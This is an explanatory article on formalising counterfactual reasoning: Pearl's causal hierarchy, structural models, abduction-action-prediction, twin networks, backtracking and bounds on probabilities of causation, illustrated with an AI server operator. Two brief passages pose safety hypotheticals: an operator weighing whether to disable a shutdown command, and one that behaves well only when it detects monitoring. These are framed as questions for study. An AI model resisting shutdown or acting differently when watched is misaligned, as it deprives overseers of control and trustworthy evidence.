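# Counterfactual reasoning in artificial agents: how counterfactual questions are formalised and why they matter for safety

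## Seeing, doing and asking what would have happened

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. In philosophy it goes back at least to David Hume and John Stuart Mill, and courts and accident inquiries use it routinely. Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have also given it a mathematical form, so that a program with a suitable model of a situation can compute what would have happened in it. An artificial agent, which is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes, may need to work out what would follow from an act it does not end up taking. The people who build it or answer for it may also want to know what it would have done in conditions that never arose.

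Suppose a company puts an AI operator in charge of a server. One night the operator restarts the server, and a few minutes later there is an outage. An analyst asks how often outages accompany restarts. This is an observational question, and she can answer it by working out what share of the nights with a restart also had an outage.

Her manager asks how often outages would occur if the company banned restarts. Counting from the records may not be enough to answer him, because they were collected without a ban, and a ban would change how the server runs. His question is interventional, which means it is about what happens across new cases when someone sets a variable to a chosen value.

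The engineer writing the incident report asks whether this outage would have occurred without this restart. This is a counterfactual question about one night that is already over. The restart may have set off a hidden fault in the server, or the power may have failed at about the same time, in which case the service would have gone down whatever the operator did. To answer the question, the engineer has to imagine that night with only the restart changed, leaving the fault and the power supply exactly as they were. If she let them vary, she would be imagining a different night and answering the manager's question instead.

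Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts causal questions into observational, interventional and counterfactual ones, and pairs these with seeing, doing and imagining. He arranges them as a ladder, with observational questions at the bottom and counterfactual ones at the top. Someone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but needs extra information to answer those above. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove a general theorem to this effect in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

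The treatment that looks better when we see who recovers can be worse when we give it to everyone. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example of a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. A number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, represents each patient's age. The physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients, those with u of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everybody else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if u is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers if u is below a slightly lower threshold, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 do. Treatment 1 looks far better only because its patients are younger. If the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1.

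A well-run experiment closes that gap, but it does not answer the engineer's question. As Pearl points out, no one can take people who have already had a drug and rerun the trial on them without it. Engineers are a little better off than physicians because they can copy a server's disk, but the copy helps only if it also reproduces the faults and failures of that particular night. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of question by time, with interventional questions typically about the future and counterfactual ones about events that have already occurred.

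Pearl notes that a civil court holds a defendant responsible for an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action. The engineer asks the same question about the AI operator's action.

### A model of the restart

Stating these questions exactly requires variables, which are quantities that can take different values. Let X=1 if the operator restarts the server and X=0 if not, and let Y=1 if there is an outage and Y=0 if not. On the night in question, X=1 and Y=1.

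Next come the background variables, the factors that the model leaves unexplained but on which everything else in it depends. Two of them matter for the outage. H is the hidden fault, which does nothing until someone restarts the server. U is an unrelated failure, such as a power cut, which causes an outage by itself. One equation ties them together:

Y = (X and H) or U

An outage occurs if the operator restarts a server that has the hidden fault, if the unrelated failure occurs, or both. The fault is present with probability 0.2, and the unrelated failure occurs with probability 0.1. H, U and X are independent of one another.

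That last assumption simplifies the example by ensuring that the operator's restarts do not cluster on nights when something is already wrong. The outage rate recorded on nights with a restart is therefore also the rate the company would get by ordering a restart every night. If the operator restarted the server whenever it detected symptoms of the fault, the records would mislead the company much as the clinic's records mislead the physicians. With the assumption, any remaining difficulty in the engineer's question comes from its being about a single case.

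The equation for Y, together with a rule for X and the probabilities, makes up a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one per variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and from background variables with a probability distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues write each equation in the form

v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where v_i is the value of the i-th variable, pa_i (for "parents") are the values of its direct causes, and u_i are the values of the background variables that bear on it. Randomness enters only through the background variables. In a model without causal loops, once their values are fixed, the equations determine everything else. This is why one can speak of holding the circumstances of a case fixed: the circumstances are the values of the background variables on that occasion.

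An intervention is a change to one of the equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. The height of the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. At first, the knob is on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. To model someone setting the flame to low without using the knob, one replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaves the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare. The gas level stays high because intervening on the flame can change its effects but not its causes, so one does not infer from the low flame that somebody turned down the knob.

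The notation for this is do(X=x): replace the equation for X by the constant x and keep every other equation as it is. In the restart example, do(X=0) deletes whatever rule the operator was following and writes "no restart" instead. The fault keeps its probability of 0.2, and the unrelated failure keeps its 0.1. The value that Y takes when X is set to x and the background variables are held fixed is the potential response, written Y_x. The analyst, the manager and the engineer are then asking for different quantities:

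- The analyst wants P(Y=1 | X=1), the probability of an outage among nights on which she sees a restart.
- The manager wants P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), the probability of an outage on a night when the company prevents a restart.
- The engineer wants P(Y_0=1 | X=1, Y=1), the probability that there would have been an outage with no restart, given that there was in fact a restart and an outage.

Unlike the others, the engineer's expression has X=1 on one side of the bar and sets X to 0 on the other. This would be a contradiction if it described one course of events, but it is coherent because both halves refer to the same values of H and U. If the fault was present that night and the unrelated failure did not occur, the outage depended on the restart. If the unrelated failure did occur, there would have been an outage anyway. The engineer does not know which case is true, and Pearl's three-step method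 for computing counterfactuals turns her uncertainty about H and U into a probability.

The operator itself needs some description as well. An agent's policy is the rule by which it maps what it has observed to what it does. If o is everything the agent has observed so far and π is its policy, then a deterministic agent does x = π(o), and an agent with some randomness in it draws x from a distribution π(x | o). In the model of the restart, the operator's policy is the equation for X. An agent's utility is a number for each outcome that ranks how good the outcome is by the agent's standard. Write it V(y), since the letter U is taken. An agent that compares acts by their consequences can then give each act x an expected utility:

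EU(x) = Σ_y P(Y=y | do(X=x)) · V(y)

That is, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability when X is set to x, and adds up the results. In this model a restart can cause an outage but cannot prevent one, so an operator whose utility depended only on avoiding outages would never restart a server. A fuller model would include a variable for the reason real operators restart servers.

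### Why "most similar" needs a rule

Well before Pearl, Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed what is arguably still the most popular account of counterfactuals in philosophy. On this account, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. To judge whether a match would have lit had someone struck it, we consider worlds in which someone strikes it and which otherwise differ from ours as little as possible. In those worlds, the room still contains oxygen and there is still no magic.

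This may be good enough for ordinary conversation, but it is hard to say what counts as similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) collects the main objections, of which the best known is Kit Fine's. Suppose that Richard Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and that he never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch is far more like ours overall than one in which the war happens, because life goes on much as it actually did. A simple reading of "most similar" therefore implies that there would have been no war.

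The same thing happens with the server. Suppose the outage that followed the restart cost the company its largest customer, and consider two worlds without the restart. In one, the outage never happens and the company's next year goes quite differently. In the other, an unrelated failure takes down the service at the same minute, and everything after that matches what actually happened. The second world may well be more similar overall to the actual one, and if that is the test, the engineer would have to report that the outage would have happened anyway. The larger an act's consequences, the more similar a world becomes to the actual one when something else produces them, so an AI system that judged its own acts by this standard would consider itself least responsible for its largest disasters.

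Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity between worlds. The most important is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then to maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match ours perfectly, then to avoid small violations. Approximate likeness in particular facts counts for little or nothing. This deals with the Nixon case, since the short circuit is one more small violation and achieves only approximate likeness. The ranking does less well with a case from Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone offers you a bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems plain that if you had bet, you would have won. That judgment holds fixed how the coin landed, which is a particular fact from after the moment when you would have bet. Lewis's ranking gives such a fact little or no weight, and he admitted he did not know what to make of cases like this.

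People seem to manage without a general rule for which similarities count, because they can judge from context. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that one can say Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had commanded in the Korean War, or, in a different conversation, that he would have used catapults. A program, however, needs a rule for which facts to carry over into the imagined case and which to drop.

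In a structural causal model, the truth of a counterfactual depends only on the equations, the actual circumstances and the intervention, not on similarity between possible worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models explains. To evaluate a counterfactual, we keep the background variables as they were, replace one equation and recompute the variables that depend on it. Nixon's short circuit is therefore included only if it was already among the actual circumstances. The coin still lands heads, provided that its equation does not include the bet. In the server example, we can include a power cut if there was one that night, but we cannot invent one to make the rest of the year match what actually happened.

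This is progress, but somebody still has to use judgment to write the equations, and a modeller who thinks that placing a bet disturbs the coin will get a different answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals reports a continuing dispute over whether one can say what a structural equation means without relying on counterfactuals. For an engineer, the benefit is that the equations make her assumptions explicit, so a colleague can dispute them one equation at a time.

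### The agent's options and the agent's conduct

An agent that plans has to predict what would follow from each available act, though it will perform at most one. In the model, it makes each prediction by replacing the equation for its own act, which is its policy, with the act being considered. Philosophers usually call the resulting statements counterfactuals too, since they apply the word to most sentences of the form "if this were so, that would be so", including some whose first half turns out to be true. Under causal decision theory, a prominent theory of rational choice, an agent should choose the act that would most likely bring about good outcomes. In Pearl's classification, the question of what an act would bring about is interventional while the choice is still open. It becomes counterfactual once the agent has seen what happened and asks what another act would have brought about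 on that same occasion.

Whether an agent will let people shut it down is a much-discussed safety question that depends on this kind of reasoning. Suppose the company tells the AI operator that it will switch the operator off at midnight, and the operator can disable the command. If the operator maximises expected utility, it predicts what would happen if it complied and if it disabled the command, then chooses the option with the higher expected utility. Whether the company keeps control therefore depends on both predictions, including the one about the act the operator doesn't choose.

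People also reason about the agent from outside. An investigator who asks what the operator would have done in other conditions is asking about its policy, so she leaves the policy in place and changes something that feeds into it. Let W=1 if the operator's input contains signs that someone is monitoring it, and suppose that on every occasion so far W was 1 and the operator behaved well. The safety question is whether it would have behaved the same way had it seen no such signs. To answer it, the investigator sets W=0, holds the other circumstances fixed and finds out what the policy then produces. This is difficult to test by experiment, because she has to watch the operator while being confident that she has removed every sign that she is watching.

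## Computing a counterfactual from a causal model

The engineer's equation is Y = (X and H) or U. She knows that X=1 and Y=1, but not whether the hidden fault H or the unrelated failure U was present that night. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, handles such cases in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction.

### The three steps on the night of the outage

Abduction means updating the probabilities of the background variables on what actually happened. Before the engineer considers the events of the night, she assigns probability 0.72 to the server having neither problem, 0.18 to the fault alone, 0.08 to the unrelated failure alone and 0.02 to both. If the server had neither problem, the restart would not have led to an outage, so she rules that out. She then divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.28, so that they add up to 1. This gives about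 0.64 for the fault alone, 0.29 for the unrelated failure alone and 0.07 for both.

In the action step, she replaces the operator's rule for restarting with X=0 and leaves the equation for Y as it is.

In the prediction step, she runs the altered model on the updated probabilities. With X=0, the equation for Y reduces to Y = U, so an outage occurs exactly when there is an unrelated failure. The probability that the outage would have happened anyway is therefore (0.08 + 0.02)/0.28, or about 0.36.

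The remaining 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64, is the probability of necessity: the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the act, given that both occurred. In symbols,

PN = P(Y_0=0 | X=1, Y=1)

Under the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not", the restart caused the outage. But a company that blamed the restart for the outage on every such night would be wrong on more than a third of them.

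### Why the manager's number is different

If the company bans restarts, outages occur with probability 0.10. The manager and the engineer both set X to 0 and end up with Y = U, but he is asking about nights in general, while she is asking about a night with an outage. The outage is evidence of an unrelated failure and raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.36, which is why her answer is higher. If she used the manager's number, she would put the probability of necessity at 0.90 and overstate the case against the operator.

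Evidence can also lower a counterfactual probability. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, describe a road beside a field with a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs only in spring and summer, when the probability of rain is 0.1. In autumn and winter it is 0.6. The two halves of the year are equally likely, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the road slippery. If someone disables the sprinkler and we know nothing about the season, the road is slippery with probability 0.35. But if we saw the sprinkler running and the road slippery, the probability that the road would have been slippery with the sprinkler off is 0.1, because it must be spring or summer.

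The gap can be much wider. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) considers a fire that needs both a lit match and oxygen, where a single coin toss decides whether both are present or both are absent. An experimenter who strikes matches regardless of the coin gets a fire half the time. But on an occasion with no match and no fire, there was no oxygen either, so striking a match could not have started a fire.

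Pearl uses this example to discuss the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that an act would have produced an outcome, given that neither occurred. For the restart, this is P(Y_1=1 | X=0, Y=0). A night with no restart and no outage had no unrelated failure, so a restart would have caused an outage only if the fault was present. The probability of that is 0.20. If the company ordered a restart every night, there would be an outage on 28% of nights.

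It also matters that the engineer changes the model instead of treating "no restart" as something she has learned. Pearl (2013) illustrates the difference with a well-known pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Only the first sentence holds Kennedy's death fixed. Similarly, if the engineer found that the log was wrong and there had been no restart, she would be certain that an unrelated failure caused the outage, because nothing else in the model could have. That has no bearing on whether there would have been an outage if the operator had left the server alone.

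### Potential responses and the general formula

The same calculation works for any model of this kind. Let u stand for the values of all the background variables together, so that in the restart example u is a pair of values for H and U. We can then write the potential response as Y_x(u), since x and u together fix the value of Y. For the restart, there are four background states:

| Hidden fault H | Unrelated failure U | Probability beforehand | Probability given the restart and outage | Y_1(u), with a restart | Y_0(u), without one |
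|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |

If e is the evidence, the probability that Y would have been y had X been x is

P(Y_x=y | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) · 1[Y_x(u)=y]

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, we add up the updated probabilities of all the background states in which Y would have been y. For the engineer, these are the last two rows of the table.

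The formula works with any evidence, and more evidence can change the answer substantially. If the engineer inspects the server and finds the hidden fault, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability of necessity rises to 0.18/0.20, or 0.90. If she finds no fault, it falls to zero. If she instead learns that there was no unrelated failure, it rises to 1. In this model, the 0.64 reflects only her uncertainty about what happened that night, because knowing H and U would settle the answer.

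The probability of necessity depends on the outcomes with and without a restart, and no one can observe both on the same night. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) notes that some statisticians, among them Philip Dawid, regard claims about such pairs of outcomes as unscientific for this reason. I think the objection is strongest when someone presents the number as a finding from outage records alone. The engineer's number comes from an equation, parts of which she can test, for instance by restarting a faulty copy of the server.

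According to Pearl (2019), the method requires both the equations and the distribution of the background variables. Many causal models specify only the probability of each variable given its direct causes. That is enough to answer the manager's question, but it generally gives only a range of possible answers to the engineer's.

### Running both worlds at once

The abduction step takes a lot of computation in large models. A set of n binary background variables has 2^n joint states, and it is not generally safe to update each variable separately. In the restart example, H and U start out independent, but observing the outage makes them dependent, because if there was no unrelated failure, there must have been a fault. If the engineer recorded only the updated probabilities of the fault (0.71) and the unrelated failure (0.36), treated the two as independent, and recomputed the night with the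 restart left in, she would get an outage probability of 0.82 instead of the correct value of 1, since the outage did happen.

Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed a way around this in 1994, called the twin network. It contains two copies of every variable except the background variables, which the copies share. One copy represents the actual night and the other, marked with a star, represents the altered one:

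Y = (X and H) or U

Y* = (X* and H) or U

X* = 0

The engineer enters X=1 and Y=1 as evidence in the actual copy and asks for the probability that Y*=1. This is an ordinary conditional probability, so she can compute it with standard software without storing the updated distribution over H and U. She needs both copies because, as Kiesel and colleagues point out in their sprinkler example, if we switch the sprinkler off in a single copy of the model, the observation that it was on has probability zero and we cannot condition on it.

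Doubling the model does not make the computation hopeless in large cases. The running time of many standard algorithms grows exponentially with a network's treewidth, which measures how densely its variables are connected. In *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022) prove that the treewidth of a twin network is at most twice that of the original network, plus one. The time needed for a counterfactual query is therefore at most roughly the square of the time needed for an ordinary one, provided that the model is fully specified, which is likely to be the harder task for an engineer.

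Kiesel and colleagues built the twin network into ProbLog, a programming language for writing logical rules in which some facts are given a probability of being true. In *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, Habib, Belle and He (2026) avoid the twin network's second copy by rewriting only the rules that mention the altered variable. They report that this cuts running time by about 35% on randomly generated test programs.

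However, the rewritten program contains only one outage variable, which describes the night without the restart. If the engineer enters the observed outage as evidence, she assumes the answer to her own question. Habib and colleagues state their correctness theorem without excluding such cases, but their algorithm as printed does not appear to handle them. The algorithm is better suited to evidence about things that the altered act could not have affected, so the twin network remains the safer choice for the engineer's question.

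### The logic of structural counterfactuals

Counterfactuals computed in this way obey some general rules. Pearl credits complete sets of axioms to two papers from 1998, one by David Galles and himself and one by Joseph Halpern. Three properties matter most:

- **Effectiveness:** if we set a variable to a value, it has that value.
- **Composition:** if a variable would have had a certain value anyway, setting it to that value changes nothing else. Replaying the night with the restart left in must therefore give back the outage, which is how we know that 0.82 was wrong.
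- **Reversibility:** suppose that forcing one service to stay up would keep a second one up, and that forcing the second to stay up would keep the first one up. Then both would be up without any forcing.

Reversibility holds because the equations must have exactly one solution. If each of two services ran only when the other did, the equations would have two solutions, one with both services up and one with both down, and the definition of a potential response would not apply. In models without causal loops, reversibility follows from composition.

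Effectiveness and composition also hold in Lewis's theory, which evaluates a counterfactual by looking at the most similar worlds where its antecedent is true. For example, when the antecedent is already true, the most similar world is the actual one, so supposing the antecedent changes nothing. Reversibility is not a law of Lewis's logic, because both services may be down in the most similar world.

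Larger differences appear with more complicated sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic, developed by R. A. Briggs in 2012, that allows "or" in the antecedent. When the gas grill's flame is on high, Lewis's theory could count "If the flame had been on low or medium, it would have been on medium" as true, since medium is arguably closer to high than low is. Briggs's logic counts it as false, because the consequent must hold under every intervention that the antecedent describes. Likewise, in Briggs's logic, "If the operator had waited or restarted a different server, there would have been no outage" is true only if both alternatives would have avoided the outage.

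Briggs's logic also differs from Lewis's in that modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B", can fail when B is itself a counterfactual. Suppose the operator restarts the server exactly when it receives an alert. Tonight it received one and restarted the server, the server had the fault, and there was no unrelated failure. The sentence "If the operator had restarted the server, then if there had been no alert, there would still have been an outage" is true, because the first supposition sets X to 1 by intervention and cuts its link to the alert. But the sentence "If there had been no alert, there would still have been an outage" is false, because without the alert the operator would not have restarted the server.

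We also can't always replace an antecedent with a logically equivalent one. "If the gas had been on medium, the meat would have been medium" is true of the grill, but it becomes false if we add "and the flame had been either on medium or not on medium" to the antecedent. The addition carries no information, but it mentions the flame, so we have to consider interventions that set the flame to each of its possible levels. A programmer who simplifies counterfactual queries with the ordinary rules of logic may therefore change the answers.

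### Changing the background instead of the laws

So far, we have represented an event that did not happen by changing one of the model's equations. In a deterministic model, we can instead keep all the equations and suppose that the background conditions were different, as von Kügelgen and colleagues explain. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because we reason backwards from the supposed event to what would have led to it.

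The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose U is a failing power supply, and the operator restarts the server exactly when it detects one, so that X = U. Tonight the power supply was failing, the operator restarted the server, and there was an outage. Would there have been an outage without the restart? On the interventional reading, we set X to 0 and leave the power supply as it was, so there would certainly have been an outage. On the backtracking reading, the operator would have left the server alone only if the power supply had been sound, so there would certainly have been no outage.

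An engineer deciding whether to blame the restart needs the interventional reading. Otherwise she will blame the operator for an outage that the power supply caused. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove more generally that two models whose equations yield the same values in every background state give the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their causal structures differ. Backtracking therefore cannot distinguish a restart that causes an outage from a restart that only shares a cause with one.

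Lewis wanted to exclude backtracking in most cases, but his general framework does not do so by itself. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and only the first person's rock hits it. Suppose that in the closest situation where the second person does not throw, the first person does not throw either. Then the bottle would not have broken if the second person had not thrown, so the second throw counts as a cause even though the rock missed.

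When the restart is independent of H and U, as in the original example, the readings can agree. We suppose that something else led the operator to leave the server alone, carry H and U over from the actual night, and get 0.36 again. But backtracking does not require us to carry them over exactly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Lucas and Kemp (2015), in which each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s and is otherwise drawn afresh. For the restart, this gives

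0.36s + 0.10(1 − s)

With s = 0, we ignore what happened that night and get the manager's 0.10. With s = 0.5, we get 0.23. As s approaches 1, the result approaches the engineer's answer.

In general, someone has to specify how likely each altered background state u* is, given the actual state u. Von Kügelgen and colleagues write this as P_B(u* | u) and compute the answer in three steps. They first condition the joint distribution of u and u* on both the actual facts and the supposed one. They then sum over u to get a distribution over u* alone. Finally, they run the unchanged equations on that distribution. In one of their examples, a variable that would have been 3 on the interventional reading could be 3, 3.5 or 4 on the backtracking reading, depending on which background values one changes. Specifying P_B therefore reintroduces the judgment of similarity that Pearl's method avoided.

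That is a drawback, but backtracking is useful for diagnosis. If the engineer asks what would have had to be different for the operator to leave the server alone, she wants to know about the power supply, and she would learn nothing about it from an intervention on X. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, while most did not when asked directly about its effects. Anyone who writes "if the operator had not restarted the server" in an incident report may therefore need to state which reading they intend.

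Some suppositions have no backtracking answer. If the operator always restarts the server when the power supply is failing, no background state allows the supply to fail while the operator does nothing. To suppose that the operator did nothing anyway, we have to break its rule. An agent that knows its own program faces a related difficulty when it considers an act that the program will not produce.

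## Why data often cannot settle a counterfactual

The engineer's figure of 0.64 came from an equation she wrote herself. If she had known only how often outages occur with and without a restart, she could not have narrowed the answer to a single number, even with unlimited data from perfect experiments.

### Two models with the same data

Take a simpler server that has an outage on half of all nights. Let U be the toss of a fair coin, worth 0 or 1, and consider two models of the outage:

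Model A: Y = U

Model B: Y = X xor U

Here "X xor U" equals 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. In model A, a restart never affects whether there is an outage. In model B, it causes an outage when U is 0 and prevents one when U is 1.

| U | A: outage without restart | A: outage with restart | B: outage without restart | B: outage with restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |

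Suppose the company decides at random each night whether to restart the server. Under either model, it will find outages on half of the nights with a restart and half of the nights without one, and a longer trial will only estimate these rates more precisely. But on a night with a restart and an outage, the probability of necessity is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. The trial measures how often outages occur in each column of the table, but it cannot show how often both columns have an outage on the same night, because each night reveals only one column.

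Bareinboim and colleagues describe two equivalent models of a patient who takes a treatment and dies. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died in one model but would have survived in the other. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem proves that this kind of ambiguity is typical. For almost any structural causal model, there is another with the same answer to every interventional question but a different answer to some counterfactual question.

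"Almost any" here means that the exceptions to the theorem take up zero volume in the space of models. We can treat a model with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, as a point in that space because a finite list of numbers describes all its counterfactual probabilities. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the space, the chance of getting an exception would be zero.

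The theorem has exceptions. Suppose X is a coin toss and Y simply copies X. An experimenter who finds that Y always equals whatever she sets X to has learned everything about the model, including its counterfactuals. Such models have zero volume, but they may be fairly common in practice, because engineers build switches and programs to behave this way. The theorem also doesn't specify how much the rival answers differ. It covers only what follows from data alone, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not rule out inferences that combine data with assumptions about the model. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine it uniquely.

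### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Data can still rule out some answers. Suppose the engineer in the original server example doesn't know the equation for Y. She knows only that the company randomised restarts for a long time, and that outages occurred on 28% of nights with a restart and 10% of nights without one.

However complicated the background variables are, they can make the outage depend on the restart in only four ways, as Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, points out for any act and outcome with two values each. Every night is therefore one of four types:

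| Type of night | Outage without restart? | Outage with restart? | Share of nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | no | no | a |
| Restart causes the outage | no | yes | b |
| Restart prevents the outage | yes | no | c |
| Doomed | yes | yes | d |

The trial gives two equations, and the shares must add up to 1:

b + d = 0.28

c + d = 0.10

a + b + c + d = 1

There are four unknowns and only three equations. Because the company randomised the restarts, the types are equally common on nights with and without one. The probability of necessity is therefore the share of nights on which a restart causes an outage, divided by the share on which an outage follows a restart:

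PN = b / 0.28

The probability of necessity now depends only on d, the share of doomed nights, which must lie between 0 and 0.10. Since b = 0.28 − d, b lies between 0.18 and 0.28, and the probability of necessity lies between about 0.64 and 1.

In general, if the outcome has probability p₁ with the act and p₀ without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, credit this result to James Robins and Sander Greenland. They derive it and several related bounds by linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values a quantity can take under constraints like the three equations above. They also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires further assumptions.

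The usual further assumption is monotonicity, which means that the act never prevents, in any single case, the outcome it makes more likely overall. For the server, this means a restart never prevents an outage, so c = 0. Then d = 0.10 and b = 0.18, and the probability of necessity is 0.64, the bottom of the range. The engineer's equation, Y = (X and H) or U, always satisfies this assumption.

To get the top of the range, suppose the server has one of two problems on some nights, but never both. On 28% of nights it has a fault H that causes an outage if someone restarts it. On 10% of nights it has a memory leak L that causes an outage unless someone restarts it:

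Y = (X and H) or (not X and L)

This model gives the same outage rates of 28% and 10%, but it has no nights on which an outage would happen with or without a restart, so every outage that follows a restart would have been avoided without it. If leaks caused half of the outages on nights without a restart and power cuts caused the other half, the probability of necessity would be 0.23/0.28, or about 0.82.

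People often restart servers to clear memory leaks, so monotonicity is doubtful here. It is easier to accept for something like a poison, which rarely prevents a death.

Sometimes the range is enough. Here every value in it is above one half, so the restart meets the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" whether or not restarts ever prevent outages. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk of an injury before holding someone responsible. If there is no confounding, meaning that nothing influences both the exposure and the injury, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half. But the probability can also be above one half when the risk increases by less. If outages occurred on 15% of nights with a restart and 10% without, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

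### What more data can add

These bounds assume that the restart in question was effectively random. If the operator chose which night to restart the server, the rates from the trial put no limits on the probability of necessity. The trial cannot rule out that the operator restarts the server only on nights when it would have failed anyway, in which case the restarts never cause the failures.

Records of what happens when people or agents choose for themselves can help settle a counterfactual. Tian and Pearl give an invented example of a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the drug looks nearly harmless. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 0.2% of them die, compared with 2.8% of those who don't choose it, so the drug looks beneficial. But the two sets of data together prove that everyone who chose the drug and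 died would have survived without it.

To see why, consider that the trial implies 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. The patients who avoid the drug by choice already account for all of these deaths, since 2.8% of half the patients is 1.4% of the whole. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability of necessity is 1. Dividing the trial's excess risk by the risk with the drug would have given 0.125 instead.

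Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers. The conclusion depends on two small rates matching exactly, and in real data sampling error could easily obscure the match. But the method is general, and a company with both a trial and a log of its operator's own decisions could use it.

The trial and the log together also provide a partial test of monotonicity, the assumption that restarts never prevent outages. If it holds, the outage rate when the operator decides for itself must lie between the 10% under a ban on restarts and the 28% under compulsory restarts. A rate of 6% would mean that some restarts prevented outages, or that the trial and the log came from different conditions. A rate inside the range would not prove monotonicity.

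Mueller, Li and Pearl point out that experiments generally cannot settle a counterfactual even with fine-grained information about each case. In the server example, more information would help on some nights but not others. Suppose the trial had also recorded each night whether the hidden fault was present. On nights with the fault, the outage rate is 100% with a restart and 10% without, so both bounds equal 0.90, and the engineer gets the same answer as from her equation, without having to assume monotonicity. On nights without the fault, the rate is 10% either way, and the bounds are 0 and 1 because, as with the coin-toss server, a restart might do nothing or might cause as many outages as it prevents. If she doesn't know whether the fault was present on the night in question, averaging over the two cases gives a range of 0.64 to 0.93.

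Most work on these quantities still aims for bounds, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) notes. Li and Pearl extend these bounds to acts and outcomes with more than two values in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*.

### The Gumbel-max convention

Researchers who want a single answer for outcomes with many values often adopt a convention about how chance works. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, begin with an example that shows why they need one. There are four possible outcomes and two acts:

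| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second act | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Someone performed the first act, and outcome 2 occurred. What would have happened under the second?

One way to draw a random outcome is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, pick a random point on the line and see which outcome covers it. For the counterfactual, we keep the same point and lay out the probabilities for the second act. If we list the outcomes in numerical order, outcome 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.50 under the first act and outcome 3 covers exactly that stretch under the second, so outcome 3 would certainly have occurred. But if we list outcome 4 before outcome 3, outcome 4 covers that stretch and would certainly have occurred instead. The order doesn't change the probabilities in the table,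 so no experiment on fresh cases can show which order is right.

Outcome 3 is also a strange answer, because it is less likely under the second act than under the first. Outcome 2 is equally likely under both acts, so it is hard to see why choosing the second act would have changed the outcome from 2 to 3.

The Gumbel-max model gives each outcome its own random score. For each outcome j, we draw a number g_j from a particular bell-like but lopsided distribution, called the standard Gumbel distribution. We then add it to the logarithm of the outcome's probability p_j and choose the outcome with the highest total:

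Y = the j that maximises log p_j + g_j

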